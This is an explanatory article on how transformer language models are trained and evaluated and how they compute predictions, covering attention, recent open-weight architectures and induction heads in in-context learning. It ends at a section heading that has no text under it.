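# Language skills in transformer language models: how they arise, how they are tested and what they show

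## What a language model is trained to do

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. It does this with arithmetic operations governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Most of these models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 in which an operation called self-attention mixes information between the words of a text. Developers train the models mainly to predict how a text continues, and nobody programs a grammar or a dictionary into them. The trained models nevertheless parse sentences, sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, translate, and answer questions about what a passage means. It matters to anyone who relies on a model whether it has the skills its test scores suggest, and that depends a good deal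 on its training.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before text reaches the model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies vary in size. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Five have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and the smallest model, meant for phones, has one of 64,256. The tokenizer with the smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens.

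The model therefore receives a sequence of token numbers rather than letters, which explains some odd failures. Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on arguments against machine minds, attributes the error to tokenization rather than any cognitive limit.

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to 1. In the book's simplified example with four candidates, a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

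Next-token probabilities also yield the probability of a whole sentence, through the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". For example, if a model gave "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first word, "dog" 0.02 after "The", and "barked" 0.05 after "The dog", the probability of "The dog barked" would be 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. Every factor is below 1, so longer sentences tend to be less probable whatever their quality, and a fair comparison needs sentences of about the same length.

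To write text, the model's software picks the next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.44 to 0.95.

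Some language models, such as BERT, learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. They do not generate running text, and researchers mostly use them to build classifiers. The models behind the well-known chatbots all predict each word from the words before it.

### The loss and the weights

Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction was. That number is the loss, and for one prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

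loss = −log p(actual next token)

Suppose the training text reads "She poured the tea into a cup" and the model has to predict the word after "a". If the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If it gives "cup" a probability of 0.05, the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.00. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

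This one loss is the same however the model spread the remaining probability over "mug", "bowl" and "xylophone". But the spread greatly affects the average loss over a large body of text, because "mug" also appears in such places and "xylophone" hardly ever does. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word actually comes next.

At the start of training the weights are random and the predictions useless. The training program runs the model on a batch of text and averages the loss over all positions. It then works out, for every weight, how the average loss would change if that weight went up slightly (the procedure is backpropagation, and the result is the gradient). Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

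new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

For example, if the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002. The program repeats this update for each batch. No human has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position.

Many kinds of knowledge can help a model lower this loss. Jurafsky and Martin point out that knowing what roses, dahlias and peonies are helps it predict "flowers" after a list of them, and that knowing arithmetic helps it continue "The square root of 4 is". Their last example, "The professor said that he", shows that a model also learns prejudices from its texts this way.

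The average loss is also used to measure a model's quality, usually as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better. For the invented dog sentence it is about 21.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so it is a poor way to compare models with different tokenizers.

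### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict tokens in a vast body of text. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on a shared corpus of 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon team's pretraining data were synthetic, meaning generated for the purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) training the two models in that series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens.

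*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate from earlier research that a college-age person has encountered about 350 million words. DeepSeek's larger figure is about 90,000 times that, or somewhat less because some words take several tokens. The comparison is also rough because people encounter words in situations that help explain them, while the model gets only the text.

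Developers also train models for much longer than they once would have for the same model size. An older rule of about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed training budget. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts this rule with recent production models, which are trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per weight. The extra training is worthwhile because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

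Corpora of this size contain examples of the tasks people later test the models on. Jurafsky and Martin mention lists of questions with answers, sentences with translations, and documents with summaries. When someone reports that a model translates although nobody trained it to, the developers usually did not intend to teach it translation, but its training data probably included translated sentences.

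Pretraining produces a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as a completion engine, good at continuing a text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses more carefully chosen text. For *K2-Horizon*, this text came to about 1.9 trillion tokens and included examples of instruction-following and transcripts of models carrying out tasks. A base model from 2026 may therefore have been trained on many examples of assistant behaviour, so its abilities are weaker evidence of what plain text alone can teach than an early base model's were.

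Post-training turns the base model into one that follows instructions, converses and solves tasks. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with good responses, and the loss is the same as before. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V4 by using both methods to train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them all. "It was trained to predict the next token" does not fully describe how a model was trained if it has been through reinforcement learning. This is one reason Millière and Buckner reject the inference that such a model can only predict tokens.

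A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer. It does not change the model's weights. With the right prompt, many tasks become next-token prediction. To classify a sentence by sentiment, Jurafsky and Martin give the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should have a high probability as the next token, and so should "Darwin" once "Charles" is added to the text. A prompt may also contain a few solved examples, and the improvement from these examples is called in-context learning.

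### Performance and competence

A model's results can depend surprisingly heavily on the prompt and on the first words of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Olmo-3-7B 500 mathematics problems, and it solved 42% of them. When they fixed the first two tokens of every answer (a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay") without changing the weights, it solved 78%. A version of the same model after reinforcement learning solved 75%.

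The cue came from the training data, where "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples used in mid-training. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model, the accuracy of answers that began with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also found that reinforcement learning mostly changed the model's predictions for the first two tokens of an answer and had little effect on later ones. In these experiments, post-training largely made the model use an ability it already had. The experiments covered small models, mostly on mathematics, with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, so they do not show what the much longer post-training of a model like DeepSeek-V4 adds.

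The 42% was a very inaccurate measure of what Olmo could do. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, terms that go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define them in a way that suits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student with exam nerves may fail despite being competent.

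Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only to discount the models' successes. They give cases where a model's failure was misleading. In one comparison, people did better than models at grammatical agreement in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

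Someone defending a model could excuse every failure as a quirk of the test, so that explanation should be tested like any other hypothesis. Lampinen removed the suspected obstacle and the score went up, whereas an unchanged score would have shown that the explanation was wrong.

A model can also pass a test without having the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that answers addition problems from a huge table of memorised sums. It may get every test item right, but it lacks competence at addition because it cannot answer a sum outside the table. A model that uses a general procedure has the competence, even if no human adds that way. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the practical rule that no single test result, pass or fail, settles whether a model has a capacity.

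### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides competence in a language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. An English speaker who has it can tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the noun next to the verb is singular, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of who and what a story is about, and understanding other people's intentions.

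Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, as part of formal competence, but they count general knowledge about what the sentence describes as part of functional competence. In one of their examples, models of the time handled the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be too.

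The division between formal and functional skills rests on evidence about the brain. Certain frontal and temporal areas respond when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not to arithmetic, logic or music. People who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still play chess and do sums. Some neuroscientists dispute this reading, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) acknowledge in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* They looked for a similar split inside five language models by finding the small part of each network that suffices for a given task. The parts for formal tasks shared little with those for functional tasks, but they also shared little with one another. A second measure did show a split, because the part that handles one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The division therefore has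 only partial support as a description of how models work inside, though it is still a sensible way to sort tests.

Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of their day to be near human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. Their assessment of functional competence is now out of date. Hanna and colleagues already noted large gains in reasoning from post-training, and by 2026 Millière and Buckner could report that leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Mahowald and colleagues' warning still holds, however. Fluent prose is evidence of formal competence, but readers are quick to take it as evidence of functional competence.

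### Questions to put to a claim

Researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as abilities, as Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains. The complaint has a basis: a review of 445 benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), found widespread weaknesses in whether the tests measure what their names promise. Someone who reads that a model "can" classify, translate or understand would do well to ask:

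- Which model was it, and at what stage of training? Mahowald and colleagues note that claims about "LLMs" often concern a model fine-tuned on the task in question or on something close to it.
- What did the testers record? The probability a model gives to a fixed answer and the text it writes in reply can lead to different verdicts, and so can two prompts or two runs.
- Could the test items, or near copies, be in the training data? With tens of trillions of tokens this is hard to rule out unless the developer publishes the data or checks for overlap.
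- Does the score survive a change of wording? A model may judge that one sentence follows from another merely because they share words, and then drop to chance when the testers remove that pattern.
- If the model failed, did the test also demand something else, such as counting letters or keeping to an unfamiliar format? And if people did better, did they get instructions and practice that the model did not?
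- What does the verb cover? "Classifies" should come with the categories and with who decided the right answers, "translates" with the languages and the judges. "Understands" may mean anything from knowing what a word means to working out what a speaker wants, and a test of the first is no test of the second.

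## How a transformer computes its next prediction

A transformer turns input tokens into probabilities for the next token through a long but fixed series of arithmetic steps. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and the models of 2026 still follow its outline. The phrase "the river bank" can illustrate the steps, assuming that each word is one token. The network has to predict what comes after "bank", and its prediction should differ from the one it makes after "the savings bank".

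### Embeddings and positions

The model first looks up each token in a table that stores a list of numbers, or vector, for every token in its vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding. In the smaller of the two models that Vaswani and colleagues built, each embedding has 512 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers like any other weights. The embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the edge of a river or a place that keeps money.

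Embeddings contain no information about word order either. Self-attention adds up contributions from different tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. Its numbers come in pairs:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

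Here pos is the position, d is the length of the vector and i is the index of the pair. The first pair repeats about every 6 positions and the last about every 60,000, so together they identify a position much as the hands of a clock identify a time. Learning the position vectors during training gave nearly identical results.

### Self-attention

Self-attention is the step that lets "river" affect the vector for "bank". One self-attention operation, called an attention head, multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices. This gives each token three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the head's output for "bank". For all tokens at once, the formula is:

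Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers of the two vectors and adding up the results. Each query and key contains d_k numbers. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

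In an invented example with d_k = 4, suppose the query of "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1, 1, −1) for "the", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "river" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "bank" itself. The dot products are 0, 4 and 2, and dividing them by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1.

| Token | Dot product | Scaled score | e^score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
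| river | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (2, 0) | (1.330, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 1) | (0.245, 0.245) |
| Total | | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (1.575, 0.245) |

The head's output for "bank" is (1.575, 0.245). If we replace "river" with "savings", which has the same key but the value (0, 2), the attention weights stay the same and the output becomes (0.245, 1.575). If the first number stood for water and the second for money, the head would have moved "bank" towards the right sense in both cases. In a trained model, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

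Without the division by √d_k, the weights in the example would be 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117, so "river" would dominate more. The effect is much larger with longer vectors. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance of d_k. Vaswani and colleagues used a d_k of 64, which makes a typical dot product about 8 above or below zero. A gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight almost 3,000 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients then become too small for the model to learn well. Dividing the scores by √64 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7.

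A model that predicts the next word also needs a causal mask, which stops information from flowing from later tokens to earlier ones. For each token, the program sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. The mask makes no difference to "bank", the last token in the example, but "river" can receive information only from "the" and from itself. During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, so without the mask the vector at "river" could include the answer, "bank".

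The mask keeps information from later tokens out of the vectors of earlier ones. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" contains nothing from "river", so later positions have to combine the two. The mask also saves computation when the model generates text. Earlier tokens' vectors do not change as the text grows, so the software can store their keys and values in a KV cache and compute only those of the new token. The size of this cache has motivated much of the redesign of transformers since 2017.

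A single head produces one weighted average, which blurs together the information it draws on. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight heads in parallel in each attention step, each with its own matrices. They gave each head vectors of 64 numbers, an eighth of 512, which keeps the total computation close to that of one head using all 512. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Because the heads have different weights, they can pick out different information. Some heads in trained models copy patterns from earlier in the text.

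### From one layer to a prediction

The layer then adds the attention output to the vector that went in. This addition, called a residual connection, means the vector at "bank" still carries its original embedding, with the contribution from "river" added. The layer also normalises the vector, rescaling it so that its numbers do not grow or shrink out of control over many layers. The 2017 model normalises after each addition, while many current models normalise the input to each step.

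The second half of a layer is a feed-forward network. It processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the smaller 2017 model, the matrix W₁ expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max operation sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ reduces the result to 512 numbers. The b terms are learned constants. Another residual connection and normalisation follow. The two feed-forward matrices have about 2.1 million weights in total, twice as many as the attention matrices in the same encoder layer.

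The output of one layer is the input to the next. By the second layer, the vector at "bank" contains information from "river", so any later token that draws on "bank" can pick up that information too. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model divides these scores by the temperature, and a softmax then turns them into probabilities for the next token.

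Vaswani and colleagues used the same matrix for the embeddings and the output, so a token's score in their model is the dot product of the final vector with that token's embedding, apart from a constant factor. The vector at "bank" starts as a representation of that word, but by the end it has to point towards the embeddings of words likely to come next.

### Why attention replaced recurrence

Before 2017, most leading translation systems used recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state, a vector that has to hold whatever the network will need later. Many of these systems also used attention. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention, and they justified this by comparing how different types of layer scale. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is the length of a vector and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that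 a convolutional layer combines. The entries are rates of growth, not exact counts.

| Layer type | Operations | Steps that must run one after another | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² × d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n × d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k × n × d² | constant | log_k(n) |

The path length between two words affects how easily a network can learn the connection between them. If "river" comes 20 words before "bank", self-attention connects the two directly, while a recurrent network has to carry the information through 20 updates of its state. During training, the signal has to travel back through all 20 updates.

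A recurrent network must compute its first 999 states before its thousandth, which limits its speed on chips built for parallel work. A transformer can process all thousand positions together during training, but it still generates text one token at a time.

Whether self-attention needs fewer operations than recurrence depends on the length of the text. It needs n/d times as many, where n is the number of tokens and d is how many numbers are in each token's vector. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs about a tenth of the operations. For a million tokens and vectors of 7,168 numbers, as in some current models, it would need about 140 times as many. Vaswani and colleagues anticipated this and suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens in very long texts, though this lengthens the paths between distant tokens.

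The smaller model in "Attention Is All You Need" has 12 layers, a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German, and a little over 60 million weights. It trained in 12 hours on eight graphics chips. The larger version translated better than any earlier system.

### Encoders and decoders

The 2017 model has an encoder and a decoder, each with six layers. The encoder processes the sentence to translate. It has no causal mask, so the vector for each word can draw on the words both before and after it. The decoder generates the translation one token at a time, using a causal mask. Each decoder layer also has a second attention step, in which the queries come from the translation so far and the keys and values come from the encoder's output.

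Most later models keep only the encoder or the decoder. Models like BERT are encoders, and the models behind the well-known chatbots are decoders without the second attention step. A decoder-only model processes a German sentence, an instruction to translate it and the English translation as one text.

DeepSeek has recently brought back the division into two halves, now to reduce the computation needed to read a prompt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with a "causal encoder" of 20 layers followed by a decoder of 20 layers, both with a causal mask. The decoder layers compute their long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output instead of from their own inputs. Most prompt tokens therefore need to pass through only the first 20 layers, which nearly halves the computation for reading the prompt. The model uses 8 billion weights per token when reading a prompt and 16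 billion when writing. This suits software agents, which typically read much more than they write.

### What current models have changed

Much of the public information about recent designs comes from open-weight models, whose developers release the weights and usually a technical report. Companies with closed models publish far less about their architecture, so the changes below may not all apply to Claude or GPT. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-sized Korean model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, and its model card lists its dimensions. These two models and the larger of the two in *DeepSeek-V4* show how much model dimensions have changed.

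| Model | Layers | Vector length | Attention heads | Vocabulary | Total weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller 2017 model | 6 + 6 | 512 | 8 | 37,000 | over 60 million | all |
| Solar Open 2 | 48 | 4,096 | 64 | 196,608 | 250 billion | 15 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 128 | about 128,000 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 96 | about 160,000 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

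Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having several heads share one set of keys and values. Solar Open 2 has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, each with vectors of 128 numbers. A layer with ordinary attention therefore stores 2,048 numbers per token, instead of the 16,384 it would store if each query head had its own keys and values. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one compressed vector per token, which all the heads share. K3 and the model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a Korean government project, both use multi-head latent attention.

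DeepSeek-V4 uses sparse attention to reduce the number of entries each query processes. In about half of its layers, the model merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small scoring network, the indexer, ranks these entries, and in DeepSeek-V4-Pro each query uses only the top 1,024. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, and each query uses all the entries. Each query also uses the last 128 tokens unmerged, since nearby words tend to matter most. With a million tokens, the cache of keys and values is about 2% of the size needed for a common form of grouped-query attention.

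*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shrinks the cache further by letting layers share entries. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model used about 437 times as much per token, so a million tokens would need nearly 390 gigabytes. One risk of the newer design is that the indexer may rank a relevant passage too low for a query to use it.

**Linear attention.** Some layers now avoid a growing cache altogether. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes one version, called Gated DeltaNet. The layer keeps a matrix S of fixed size and updates it at each token:

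S′ = αS

e = v − S′ᵀk

S = S′ + βkeᵀ

output = Sᵀq

Here q, k and v are the token's query, key and value. The layer first multiplies the matrix's old contents by a factor α between 0 and 1. It then looks up what the matrix returns for k, computes the error e between that result and v, and adds a correction scaled by β. Suppose α and β are close to 1, and a token with the key (1, 0) stores the value (2, 0). If a later token has the same key but the value (0, 2), a lookup with (1, 0) then returns roughly (0, 2). A layer that only added new entries would return (2, 2), the sum of the old and new values.

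The computation in a linear layer grows in proportion to the length of the text, while its memory stays the same size. This is a kind of recurrence, and it has a weakness of recurrent networks, which is that a matrix of fixed size cannot keep every detail of a long text. Developers therefore combine linear layers with attention layers. The Qwen design has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 attention layers. Among the seven models from 2026 compared in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the median share of layers with access to the whole text is also about one in four.

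The mixture does not seem to reduce quality. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a model with 25 billion weights on 480 billion tokens each. The version with ordinary attention throughout averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. A hybrid in which three out of four layers used only the last 128 tokens averaged 51.2%. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% and beat ordinary attention on eight of the nine, losing on one coding test. This was one comparison at a moderate size, and the Qwen Team acknowledges that it does not show which part of the design produced the gain. None of the nine benchmarks mainly tests finding details in very long texts, where a fixed-size memory should have the most trouble.

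**Positions.** Many models have replaced the added position vectors with rotary position embeddings. These treat each pair of numbers in a query or key as an arrow and turn it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows then depends on how far apart the tokens are, wherever they are in the text. If both arrows start as (1, 0) and turn 30 degrees per position, tokens at positions 3 and 5 have a dot product of cos 60°, or 0.5, and so do tokens at positions 103 and 105. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 numbers of each query and key.

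Solar Open 2 and K3 have no position encoding. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running models, K3 gets word order from its linear layers, which process tokens in sequence. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier model near the frontier that omitted position encoding from every layer. The Qwen Team tried removing it from its attention layers and saw little difference in pretraining. After post-training, however, the version without position encoding was much more likely to keep writing without stopping, so the team kept the rotary method.

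**Gated layers and mixtures of experts.** DeepSeek-V4 uses a gated feed-forward network called SwiGLU. It makes two expanded copies of the vector, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the two number by number, so one copy controls how much of the other gets through. The larger change is the mixture of experts, which replaces one big feed-forward network with many smaller ones called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The experts have no assigned subjects and develop their roles during training.

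DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 such experts in each layer and uses six of them per token, plus one that always runs. The dimensions in the report imply that the experts account for about 1.55 trillion of its 1.6 trillion weights. In the first three layers, a fixed rule chooses the experts from the token alone, so "bank" goes to the same experts whether it follows "river" or "savings". K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, plus two that always run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives a similar ratio, with 42 billion of 816 billion weights active. The total number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much computation each prediction takes.

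In their residual connections, DeepSeek-V4 and the Qwen model carry four parallel vectors per token between layers instead of one. K3 instead lets a layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers, using attention weights to set how much it takes from each. Raschka reports that this improves results slightly but consistently, for about 4% more training cost. Kimi says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, but attributes this to better data and training methods as well as the new design, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the design.

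The Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also have large tables of vectors for short sequences of tokens. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, these tables cover sequences of two, three and four tokens and have 196 billion weights. A model with such a table can look up one vector for "river bank", so it may partly distinguish the two senses of "bank" without using attention.

### Attention weights as explanations

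Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, and they showed heads whose weights seemed to follow the structure of a sentence. But the formula does not support reading the weight of 0.665 on "river" as the share of the prediction that is due to "river".

An attention weight sets how much of a token's value a head mixes into its output, so a token's effect depends on both its weight and its value. In the example, "river" and "savings" had the same weight but pushed "bank" in opposite directions. "The" had a weight of 0.090 but contributed nothing because its value was (0, 0). Different sets of weights can also produce the same output. If the text were "in the river bank" and "in" also had the value (0, 0), the head could shift weight between "in" and "the" without changing its output.

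A large weight may mean that a head has nothing to contribute. In the standard formula the weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant, so heads often put most of their weight on an uninformative token, known as an attention sink. Partly to reduce this, A.X K2 adds a gate that can turn down the output of each head. DeepSeek-V4 instead adds a learned term to the total that the softmax divides by. If that term had a score of 2 in the "bank" example, the three weights would fall to 0.054, 0.399 and 0.147, which add up to about 0.6. The output would shrink in the same proportion, to (0.946, 0.147).

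Beyond the first layer, the vector at the position of "river" already includes information from earlier tokens, so a weight on that position is not a weight on the word "river" alone. Each head is also only one of many, with 7,808 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro (61 layers of 128 heads), and later layers can amplify, cancel or leave unused what any head adds. Information about "river" can also reach "bank" through a linear layer or a lookup table, where an ordinary attention chart would not show it.

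A researcher can test whether "river" mattered to a prediction by replacing it with "savings" and seeing how the probabilities of the next token change. They can test a particular head by removing or altering its output and making the same comparison. The attention weights help researchers choose which heads to test.

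## How a model picks up patterns from its prompt

A model given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →" will probably continue with "late", even though the word "opposite" never appears in the prompt. This ability is called in-context learning. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so anything the model picks up from the examples must be in the vectors it computes while processing them. Researchers have traced parts of in-context learning to particular attention heads, and the best understood of these do something close to copying.

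### Few-shot prompts and GPT-3

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of each task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead put the whole task into the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one solved example, and a few-shot prompt contained as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

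| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, answered from memory), accuracy | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| CoQA (a series of questions about a passage), F1 score | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |

The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer. On TriviaQA, the few-shot score was the highest yet for a model answering from memory, including fine-tuned models. The solved examples did not contain the answer to the new question, so the seven-point gain presumably came from showing the model what sort of answer to give.

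The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew with model size. GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had already seen in training.

### Induction heads

The simplest pattern in a text is repetition. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repetitions. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token.

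One of their test passages was the opening of *Harry Potter*, which keeps mentioning the Dursleys. Suppose the tokenizer splits that name into "Durs" and "leys", the name has appeared once, and the text has just reached "Durs" again. The model can then complete the name in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at "leys" now contains the information that "Durs" came before it.
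2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the query of the new "Durs" with the keys of the earlier tokens. Its weights make this query match the key of any token that came after a "Durs", so most of the attention goes to "leys".
3. The head adds the value of "leys" to the vector at the current position, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

A single ordinary layer cannot do this. In the first layer, the key of "leys" comes from the embedding of "leys" alone, so it does not indicate that "leys" follows "Durs". A head could find the earlier "Durs", but the vector there contains no information about "leys" because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens.

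Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the design of the network. They mixed the key of each token with the key of the token before it:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, a number between 0 and 1. If s is 0.5, half of the new key for "leys" comes from "Durs", and one layer is enough to find the match. One-layer models normally showed little in-context learning, but they developed it with this change. Deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual.

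To identify induction heads, researchers give the model a sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time and makes it more probable. The model cannot have memorised a random sequence, and the head's rule works for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The test therefore bears on a common sceptical view of language models. Millière and Buckner describe the more careful version of that view as the claim that models interpolate between memorised examples and fail on anything too different from them.

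However, the rule is narrow and can lead to wrong predictions. After induction heads formed, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the passage, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The pattern also need not repeat exactly. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer circuit can combine long and short matches. For example, if the last three tokens have not occurred together before, the circuit can still use what followed the last two or the last one. Statistical language models did much the same before neural networks replaced them.

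### How much in-context learning comes from induction heads

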